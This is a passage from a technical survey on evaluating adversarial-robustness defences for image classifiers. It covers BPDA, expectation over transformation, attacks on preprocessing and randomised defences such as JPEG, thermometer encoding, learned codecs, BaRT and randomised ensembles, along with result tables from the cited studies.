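Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) attacks a network behind a preprocessing step that has no usable gradient. It runs the real step to compute the system's output but uses a smooth approximation of the step to compute gradients, much as attacks on spiking networks do. BPDA is the usual way to test systems that fail RobustBench's condition on gradients.

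### Rounding, compression and thermometer encoding

An attacker's changes are small and finely patterned, so a step that discards fine detail might remove them and still leave enough of the picture to classify. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried two simple steps of this kind on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits leaves eight levels for each colour value. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the finest. If an attacker adds a faint, fine pattern, its strength often rounds to zero.

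*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) coarsens pixel values to help the network learn a nonlinear response. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks that respond almost linearly to their inputs. The encoding represents each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, which gives the network a separate weight for each step in brightness and so makes a nonlinear response easier to learn.

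All three steps involve rounding, and bit-depth reduction is the simplest to analyse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it for k levels as

$$T(x)=\frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x+0.5\rfloor}{k-1},$$

where x is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With k = 8, the levels are 1/7 or about 0.143 apart, and seven thresholds lie halfway between them. The slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, so PGD has nothing to follow.

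An attacker with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) can push a pixel value across a threshold if the value starts within 0.031 of that threshold. The zone around each threshold is 0.062 wide, and the seven zones together cover 43% of the range. If pixel values are evenly spread, 43% of them can cross a threshold, and each one that does changes by 0.143 after rounding, or 4.6 times the budget. The other 57% cannot change after rounding.

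For a linear model, rounding blocks most of the attacker's changes but enlarges the rest by exactly enough to compensate on average. An attacker trying to raise a value with a positive weight succeeds only if the value lies just below a rounding threshold, which is true of 7 × 0.031 = 21.7% of values. Each of those rises by 0.143, so the average rise is 0.217 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without rounding.

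Rounding the input can improve robustness if few values lie near a threshold. Most pixels in the handwritten digits of MNIST are almost black or almost white. If each pixel is rounded to one of two levels, with the threshold at 0.5, an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.3 can move only values between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that this rounding substantially improved robustness on MNIST, and they could prove that some of the protection holds against every attack within that limit. Rounding worked less well on small pictures of clothing and gave no substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet.

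They also chose levels to suit each dataset, so that common colours would lie far from any threshold, but this also failed against BPDA on the harder datasets. Colours in photographs don't form well-separated groups, so a few widely spaced levels destroy information the classifier needs, while many closely spaced levels leave a large share of pixels near a threshold.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

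BPDA replaces one factor in the chain rule: J_g, the table of slopes of the preprocessing step g, which rounding fills with zeros. Athalye and colleagues observed that many preprocessors return an image close to the one they receive, so that g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a slope of one for every value. Putting its slopes in place of J_g gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)} .$$

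The attacker applies g to the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at g's output, and uses that gradient to take a PGD step from the current image.

With the eight levels above, a pixel value of 0.480 is rounded to 0.429. If the classifier's gradient there is positive, BPDA raises the pixel in steps of 0.008, to 0.488, 0.496 and 0.504. The first two steps leave the classifier's input unchanged, but the third crosses the threshold at 0.5, and the rounded value jumps to 0.571. A pixel that starts at 0.430 would stop at 0.461 without crossing a threshold, but under the l-infinity norm this doesn't limit how far the attacker can move other pixels, because every pixel has its own budget.

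The identity is a special case. In general, an attacker can choose any smooth function s that behaves like g and use its slopes instead:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

The same replacement works for a layer inside the network. For rounding, Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of all the levels c₁ to c_k, in which nearer levels count for more:

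$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{t} c_t\,e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}} .$$

As α grows, this curve approaches the real staircase. With two levels and α = 10, it is S-shaped, with a slope of 5 at the threshold and about 0.05 at a pixel value of 0.2, so the gradient gives more weight to pixels near the threshold.

The attacker has to keep the real g in the forward pass. If the attacker used the identity there as well, g would drop out of the calculation, leaving the blind attack on f alone. Using a closer stand-in on both passes would produce images that work against the stand-in, but the real g might still undo them. Running the real g also lets the attacker see which pixels have crossed a threshold. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both passes, the attack had no effect against PixelDefend, a purifier described below, and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer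 encoding.

BPDA works when the stand-in's slopes match g's average response to changes about as large as the budget. The identity meets this condition for rounding when values are evenly spread, because a change of 0.031 before rounding produces an average change of 0.031 after it. Any single step may be wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD. BPDA can also help when g has a misleading gradient, as Boytsov and colleagues' front end did.

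### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine ICLR 2018 defences with BPDA, EOT (averaging over random draws) and related methods. The table starts with the seven defences that have obfuscated gradients. Of these, only Defense-GAN partly withstood the attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are for a perturbation budget of 0.031, except in the last row, where it is 0.015.

| Defence | Dataset | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under the new attacks |
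|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
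| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Buckman and colleagues could not run PGD on a thermometer-encoded image, so they wrote an attack that searches over the encoded digits. A network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with a ramp on the backward pass only. The ramp stays at zero until the pixel value passes the digit's threshold, then rises with the pixel value. Accuracy fell to 1% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

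The original paper's strongest claim was 79.16% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. The previous best was 50%. But adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the roughly 80% that remained under the white-box attack. This was suspicious because an attack with full access to the network should be at least as effective as one without it. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

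A network adversarially trained without the encoding keeps 47% accuracy under the same group's attacks, 17 points more than the encoded network. Athalye and colleagues attribute this gap to the attack used in training. The search over encoded digits found comparatively weak adversarial examples, and the network learned to resist only those. Gradient masking therefore inflated the test score and also prevented the network from learning from stronger examples.

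Guo and colleagues tested five transformations. The three simpler ones were bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and averaging the predictions over random, rescaled crops of the image. The other two rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and finds the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches of clean photographs, so the classifier never receives a pixel that the attacker has changed.

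Guo and colleagues wanted the preprocessing step g to be complex, without usable gradients and possibly random, so that the system would be hard to attack even for someone who knew how it worked. But their "gray-box" attacker knew only the classifier's weights and was unaware of the defence. The best defence stopped 60% of those attacks. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defences directly. To compute gradients, they replaced bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity function. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the random choices, for cropping, and combined the two methods for total variation minimisation and image quilting. At the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and the attacker could make the classifier output any chosen wrong label every time. Athalye and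 colleagues acknowledged that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know its exact procedure.

JPEG preprocessing also failed in more recent tests. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 0% accuracy for four ImageNet networks behind JPEG preprocessing when the attack uses BPDA with either PGD or AutoAttack.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its designers proposed it for recognising adversarial examples, not as a defence. An attack that tried to lower the measure failed completely, because an image's nearest neighbours keep changing as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues succeeded with a much simpler attack that ignored the detector and made images the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

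PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates how probable each pixel value is, and moves the input towards a more probable image within a set distance. Its designers reported 46% accuracy for an ordinary classifier behind it. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because backpropagating through such a long computation would make gradients vanish and take a lot of compute. BPDA avoids this by treating PixelDefend as the identity function on the backward pass, and it lowered accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network made the network no more robust.

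Defense-GAN's designers tested it with a white-box attack that computed gradients back through the defence's search for the closest generated image. The attack fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. Such a low success rate for an unlimited attack is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. They found one for every image, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. These examples would defeat Defense-GAN if its search were perfect, because it would return them unchanged. In practice, the search usually ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier labels correctly. A BPDA attack on the real system succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

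Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues completed the attack in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They also searched among the generator's outputs, but added random noise to each candidate and maximised the average loss over the noisy copies. This favours images whose neighbours the classifier also mislabels, so an imprecise search is likely to end at another mislabelled image. Accuracy fell to 3% at the budget that had previously left 55%, and to 5% with the settings recommended by Defense-GAN's designers. None of the seven defences therefore kept more than 9% accuracy.

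### Learned compression and realistic pictures

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for preprocessing in *Keep It Real*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. They tested learned codecs, neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Developers train a codec to keep the compressed file small and the rebuilt image close to the original. Some also train it for realism, so that its outputs look like natural photographs. If a realistic codec discards the texture of a tree's leaves, it generates a plausible new one.

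Räber and colleagues argue that realism helps because it keeps the rebuilt image similar to those the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail obscures the attacker's changes. They varied realism within a single network by using CRDR, a codec with a realism setting. They also compared Hyperprior, a codec trained without realism, with HiFiC, a realistic one.

They put each codec in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and attacked the result with several versions of PGD. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under a perturbation budget of 4/255. Most of the attacks took ten steps, but the one with a trained stand-in took 100. The stand-in is a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the codec. For JPEG, "real gradients" means the gradients of a smooth version of JPEG.

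| Codec | No attack | Blind PGD | PGD, real gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

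Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD through the codec had no effect, and replacing the codec's gradients with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy. BPDA with the U-Net stand-in reduced accuracy to below 1%. An attack can therefore need BPDA even when the codec is a fully differentiable neural network.

Among these codecs, the high-realism version of CRDR was the most robust under both stand-ins. Under PGD with real gradients, only Hyperprior scored higher, and its gradients are masked. CRDR's real gradients were much more effective than either stand-in, whereas Hyperprior's were less effective. But a test on 5,000 images showed that ten PGD steps were far too few.

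| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Nearly half of the apparent robustness disappeared. The figures then levelled off, so more steps of the same attack would probably lower them only a little. Some of the gap between the two versions comes from their different accuracy on clean images (62.02% against 46.14%). But the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for the other, so realism does appear to make this attack harder.

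Räber and colleagues conclude that the cause is realism, not gradient masking. They point out that accuracy falls to 1.30% when the budget rises to 16/255, as it should if the attack is working. They also found that the loss around attacked images was no more uneven at higher realism (a standard deviation of 0.316) than at low realism (0.334).

This is good evidence that realism adds no further masking, but both versions may already have some. The loss for the classifier alone was much smoother, at 0.054. At 16/255, the attack worked better with the U-Net stand-in than with the real gradients, which suggests that the real gradients are a poor guide for the attack, at least at large budgets. Every attack in the study was a form of PGD, so a search without gradients, such as Square Attack, would have been a useful check and might have lowered the 19.22% further.

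The same study refutes the group's earlier claim that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG and a budget of 8/255, PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy. When the attack used a single round to find the adversarial images, the 50-round system classified only 7.10% of them correctly, because one round approximates fifty well and gives far more useful gradients.

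CRDR is fast enough to use, taking about 1.5 seconds per 100 images compared with 0.5 seconds for the classifier. It is much less useful in front of a network that is already robust. Räber and colleagues added it to eleven adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. Under PGD at 4/255, the losses ranged from 3.9 to 6.0 points. They suggest that the codec may discard features that robust networks rely on, or that these networks may have adapted too closely to clean or PGD-altered images, but they didn't test either explanation.

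The study leaves out codecs that use diffusion models, the most realistic kind, because attacking them takes too much computation. It also doesn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. Learned codecs also have their own weaknesses. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that use a codec's gradients to find small input changes that ruin the rebuilt picture. Räber and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on the high-realism CRDR, but distorting the picture was a poor way to fool the classifier behind it, which kept 55.67% accuracy at 4/255.

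### When the identity is a poor stand-in

Realistic codecs and diffusion purifiers both add detail that was not in the input, so their outputs can differ considerably from it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) maps how several purifiers alter a clean image. A mean filter, a Gaussian filter and JPEG barely changed it. Diffusion purifiers made stronger changes that followed the structure of the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the identity function approximates the simple filters reasonably well but diffusion purifiers badly.

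They support this with attack results, but they did not attack each defence directly. They made all the adversarial images by attacking one fast diffusion purifier, DDIM, and then tried them on the others. Two of the attacks used the same number of steps and random draws, but one used the identity in the backward pass and the other used DDIM's real gradients. The table shows how often each attack fooled a ResNet-50 behind the purifier, with a budget of 4/255.

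| Purifier tested | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack on DDIM, identity | Attack on DDIM, real gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |

Real gradients helped against every purifier, but by far the most against DiffPure. A tester who used only the identity would have thought DiffPure much safer than it was. The 54.2% for JPEG is weak evidence about how BPDA performs against JPEG itself, because the attacker in this experiment never used JPEG, and direct attacks on JPEG have reduced accuracy to almost zero.

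A small visible change is also only a rough guide to whether the identity will work, which depends on how the purifier's output changes when its input changes. If a purifier darkened every pixel by the same amount, the picture would look noticeably different, but the identity would still have exactly the right slopes. If it instead replaced every picture of a dog with the same clean photograph of a dog, the attacker's changes would barely affect the output, and the identity would be wrong about nearly all of them.

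Evaluations of purifiers still treat the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, often because exact gradients take a lot of time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives this reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the attack with identity gradients fooled that defence on 64.0% of images, and the attack with real gradients fooled it on 91.2%. *PurSAMERE* (2026), whose purifier runs an optimisation for each image, also uses identity gradients and runs the attack for up to 200 steps to compensate for the approximation. Extra steps help if the gradient errors vary from step to step and cancel out, but not if the errors are in the same direction every time.

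An attack may still fail when the attacker trains a better stand-in for the preprocessing step. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 images with a perturbation size of 8/255. Accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after. They suspect that the U-Net could not capture how much the purifier's output varies between runs.

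## Testing a defence that uses randomness

Some defences draw random numbers at inference, for instance to crop the image, add noise to it or choose among several networks. Unlike a fixed preprocessing step, they can give different answers for the same image, so a tester needs a rule for scoring images that the system gets right only some of the time. The tester also needs an attack that works on most random draws rather than on one.

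### Three counting rules

Single-draw robust accuracy is the probability that one run still gives the right label after the most harmful allowed change. In the earlier example, the system misclassifies the image on 30% of draws after that change, so its single-draw robust accuracy on that image is 70%. Theoretical papers mostly use this measure. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the system's long-term average performance.

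Worst-of-N robust accuracy is the probability that N runs all give the right label. If each run is independently right 70% of the time, the worst-of-10 accuracy is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The measure suits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes such an attacker. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) had already defined an attacker's success in terms of N submissions to the system.

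Majority-vote robust accuracy applies when the operator runs the system several times on each input and returns the most common label. With eleven runs, the right label gets at least six votes about 92% of the time.

If p is the probability of a right answer under the most harmful change, the image contributes one of these amounts to the score:

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{single draw}}\qquad \underbrace{p^{N}}_{\text{worst of }N}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}}_{\text{majority vote of }n}$$

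The tester then averages over all test images. For a deterministic system, p is 0 or 1 for every image, so the three rules agree and give ordinary robust accuracy. When p is between 0 and 1, the rules differ widely.

| Share of draws with a wrong label | One draw right | All of ten right | Majority of eleven right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |
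| 30% | 70% | 2.8% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 24.7% |

The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. Suppose a randomised system has p = 0.7 on every image and a deterministic system is right on 65% of images, whichever rule is used. The randomised system scores higher on a single draw (70%) and with voting (92%), but much lower against an attacker with ten tries (2.8%).

A tester can apply the worst-of-N rule by accident. Many attacks check the label after every step and stop at the first error. If each check uses a fresh random draw, an image that the system gets right 97% of the time has only a 5% chance of being classified correctly in all 100 checks. To avoid this, the tester can save the final altered image, run the system on it many times, record p, and compute all three scores from those records.

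Voting takes more computation. According to the appendix to a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, discussed below, one run is enough for defences with little randomness, while random crops need about 30 and the most random designs need 500 or more. The appendix also mentions systems that average the scores instead of voting on the labels, and a stricter design that rejects an input unless every run agrees.

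### Expectation over transformation

The attacker can't know which numbers the defence will draw, so they should look for a single change that does well on average. If θ stands for the numbers drawn and t_θ(x) for the image after the random transformation, the attacker tries to maximise the average loss over all values of θ.

The distribution of θ doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate that average from m fresh draws:

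$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(t_\theta(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t_\theta(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_{\theta_j}(x)),y\big).$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed expectation over transformation (EOT) in 2018. The attacker averages the gradient over random draws of the defence's transformation, and each PGD step uses the sign of that average. If the transformation also contains an operation with no usable gradient, the attacker applies BPDA within each draw.

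Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each slope. Suppose the slope for one pixel value averages +0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 30 draws gives the correct sign 86% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it 98% of the time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT on the random defences in their study of ICLR 2018 papers. Xie and colleagues had proposed one of these, random resizing and padding, which rescales a photograph to a random size and places it in a slightly larger frame filled with zeros. The strongest attack they tried computed its change to the image using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions. The change fitted that set too closely, and the defence kept 32.8% accuracy. Averaging over 30 new random draws at each step reduced accuracy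 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. That test counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so the defence would fail under any of the three counting rules.

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some of the values in each layer of a network to zero, with probabilities that depend on the size of each value. An attack using ten random draws per step reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same budget. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

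### Attacks that don't average

These results made EOT the usual tool for testing random defences. Many researchers concluded that attacks without it would fail, and that the older defences had at least forced attackers to do more work. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) checked this by repeating five published attacks without EOT, using a single random draw at each step. With EOT, all five had succeeded on 100% of images.

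| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Step size with EOT | Steps without EOT | Step size without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
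| Statistical detector (Roth and colleagues) | 100 × 40 | 0.2/255 | 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the success to running more steps with a smaller step size, but only the last two attacks made both changes. The attack on random crops used smaller steps but no more of them, and the attacks on resizing and pruning worked without either change. These three attacks computed between 10 and 150 times fewer gradients than the versions with EOT.

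The evidence about random classifiers comes from those three defences. The k-winners-take-all network isn't random, and earlier attackers used averaging to smooth out its jumps. Roth and colleagues' method is a detector that adds noise to an image to check whether it is adversarial.

PGD can work without EOT because the randomness in its gradients averages out over many steps. In the one-pixel example above, about 579 of 1,000 single-draw steps would go the right way and 421 the wrong way, so the pixel moves in the right direction overall. Small steps help because successive gradients are then computed at nearly the same image.

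EOT helps when the randomness is strong enough. Gao and colleagues compared attacks that computed the same total number of gradients, which is the number of steps times the number of random draws averaged per step. Against a defence that added noise of a randomly chosen type and strength, 100 steps with one draw and ten steps with ten draws both succeeded on nearly every ImageNet image. They then tested networks trained with Gaussian noise and given noise of the same strength at inference. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for long enough. At 0.50, which is about 128 colour levels, 100 steps with ten draws made the system output a chosen wrong label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw.

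This fits the earlier results in which EOT revealed a defence's weakness that ordinary PGD had missed. Popovic and colleagues' attack on noise injection took ten steps with or without EOT, so the version with EOT computed up to 25 times as many gradients. A longer attack without EOT might have closed part of the gap in attack success. A tester with enough computing power is safest running both kinds of attack and tuning the step size for each. In the appendix, attacks without EOT worked best with small steps, while those with EOT worked best with larger ones.

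### What noise does in a one-dimensional model

Gao and colleagues also asked why random preprocessing appears to work. They call a classifier invariant to a transformation if it gives every input the same label whether or not the transformation is applied, for every random draw. An invariant classifier gains nothing from the defence, since any adversarial example for the classifier alone also fools the defended system. But a classifier that isn't invariant makes errors on ordinary inputs once they are transformed, so developers train it on transformed images to restore its accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection.

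They demonstrate the argument on inputs that are single numbers. Two equally common classes, −1 and +1, produce inputs that follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with variance 1. The best classifier answers +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. It is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

An attacker may shift the input by up to 0.5, and the best attack always shifts it towards the other class. The classifier then stays correct only on inputs that lie more than 0.5 from zero on the correct side. These inputs make up Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of the total, or 82.2% of those it classified correctly before the attack.

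The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1. The centres of the two bell curves move to 0 and 2, and their standard deviation grows from 1 to √2. If the classifier still uses zero as its threshold, it outputs +1 too often. It correctly classifies Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of inputs from class +1 but only half of those from class −1, an average of 71.1%. Under attack, these accuracies fall to 85.6% and 36.2%, an average of 60.9%. Of the inputs classified correctly without the attack, 60.9/71.1 = 85.7% are still classified correctly under it, a higher share than before.

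Retraining moves the threshold to 1, midway between the new centres. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% and accuracy under attack to Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%, so 83.9% of correct answers remain correct under attack. The operator then takes a majority vote over many draws. The retrained classifier outputs +1 on more than half of draws exactly when the original input is positive, so the vote always matches the undefended classifier's output.

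| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, all inputs | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the last column. By that measure, accuracy trades off against robustness, because the noise raises robustness and each step that repairs accuracy lowers robustness again. RobustBench and most papers use the term for the column before it, which counts every test input. By that definition, the noise lowered robust accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%, and the steps that repaired accuracy raised it again.

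The last column rises because the noise removes fragile correct answers from the calculation. Many inputs from class −1 that lay near the threshold are now wrong before the attack begins, so they can't count as successes for the attack. This effect accounts for the whole increase in Gao and colleagues' own example, which has a budget of 1. The share of correct answers that survive rises from 59.4% to 70.4% with noise, then falls to 65.8% after retraining, but accuracy under attack over all inputs is exactly 50% at all three stages.

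They proved the trade-off for this model, with noise of variance 1 and a budget of 1. The theorem does not directly cover images or deep networks, so they studied those with experiments.

### The BaRT experiments

BaRT, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the most elaborate defence of this kind. For each input, it picks several of 25 image transformations at random and applies them in a random order with random settings. It remained unbroken for three years, until Sitawarin and colleagues defeated it with a complicated adaptive attack.

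Gao and colleagues tested up to six of the defence's transformations, because training networks on the full defence's output takes too much computation. The six were random noise, two kinds of blur, a whirlpool distortion, colour rounding, and the deletion of random frequency patterns. The classifier was a ResNet-34 that correctly labelled 96.9% of images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack was Auto-PGD with 200 steps, a budget of 8/255 and no EOT, and the system took a majority vote over 500 runs.

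Researchers attacked a classifier defended by BaRT before and after training it on BaRT's output. Before this training, the transformations reduced clean accuracy but stopped many attacks. Afterwards, clean accuracy was above 90%, but the same attack succeeded on nearly every image. Most of the protection disappeared early in training, before the classifier had recovered most of its accuracy.

A similar experiment in the appendix added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. The attack's goal was to make the system output one chosen label. It used a perturbation budget of 8/255, 100 steps and 20 draws per step.

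| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before training on noise | Attack success, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

The system in the last row has an attack success of 0.0%, but its clean accuracy is 10.1%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. An attacker can't control its answer because the image barely affects it. Reporting only attack success would make the system look perfectly robust.

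After training, attacks also succeed less often as the noise grows, and these systems do use the image. The networks may have learned some real resistance from noisy training data. However, the figures are for attacks aimed at a single target label, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label would succeed more often.

Gao and colleagues conclude that random preprocessing defences "do not introduce inherent robustness to the prediction task". They contrast these defences with adversarial training, which also lowers clean accuracy but doesn't depend on errors introduced at inference. They expected diffusion purifiers to have the same weakness as random preprocessing but lacked the resources to test one.

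They allow two exceptions. The first is that random preprocessing makes an attack harder for someone who knows little about the transformations and can submit only a few queries. Even then, the attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on a private copy, unless the operator keeps changing them. The second is randomised smoothing, which uses noise to prove that a prediction is stable.

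The experiments support the conclusion for defences whose developers train the classifier to ignore the randomness. Gao and colleagues suggest that a defence might get round it by making answers vary on attacked inputs but not on ordinary ones. To do this, they suggest choosing at random among parts of a problem, or among models, that need different attacks.

### Whether randomness can help in principle

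That idea can't work in the one-dimensional model, because shifting the input towards the other class is the best attack on every draw. Randomness can help more when different draws have different weak points and no single change to the input exploits them all.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated attack and defence as a two-player game. They proved that, for tasks with two classes, a mixture of classifiers can beat any deterministic one. The mixture usually runs the original classifier, but sometimes runs a second one that is the best response to attacks on the first. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't use randomness and incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, which isn't part of the usual definition of robust accuracy.

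In their illustration, an attacker can succeed on eight points against an ordinary classifier and on seven after adversarial training. Against an equal mixture of two classifiers, the attacker always succeeds on two points and succeeds half the time on nine others, for an average of 6.5. This is a gain under the single-draw rule, but an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed on all eleven.

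In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) allowed the attacker to randomise as well. They proved that this version of the game always has an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own strategy.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on adversarial images made to fool the first, and used the second network 20% of the time. Against a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. The researchers knew the exact probability of using each network, so the attack could compute the average loss without sampling.

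Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can miss errors even when it computes the average exactly. Suppose an attacker may move an input by a total distance of 1. Classifier A errs once the input has moved 0.9 to the right, classifier B errs once it has moved 0.9 upwards, and the system picks one of them at random. Moving the input 1 to the right makes A err and halves the system's accuracy. But the gradient of the average loss can point diagonally, since both classifiers contribute to it. PGD then moves the input 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, and neither classifier errs.

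Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most often. For each network it estimates the nearest border with another class, tries a change that would cross it, and keeps the change unless the system's average accuracy rises. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
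|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
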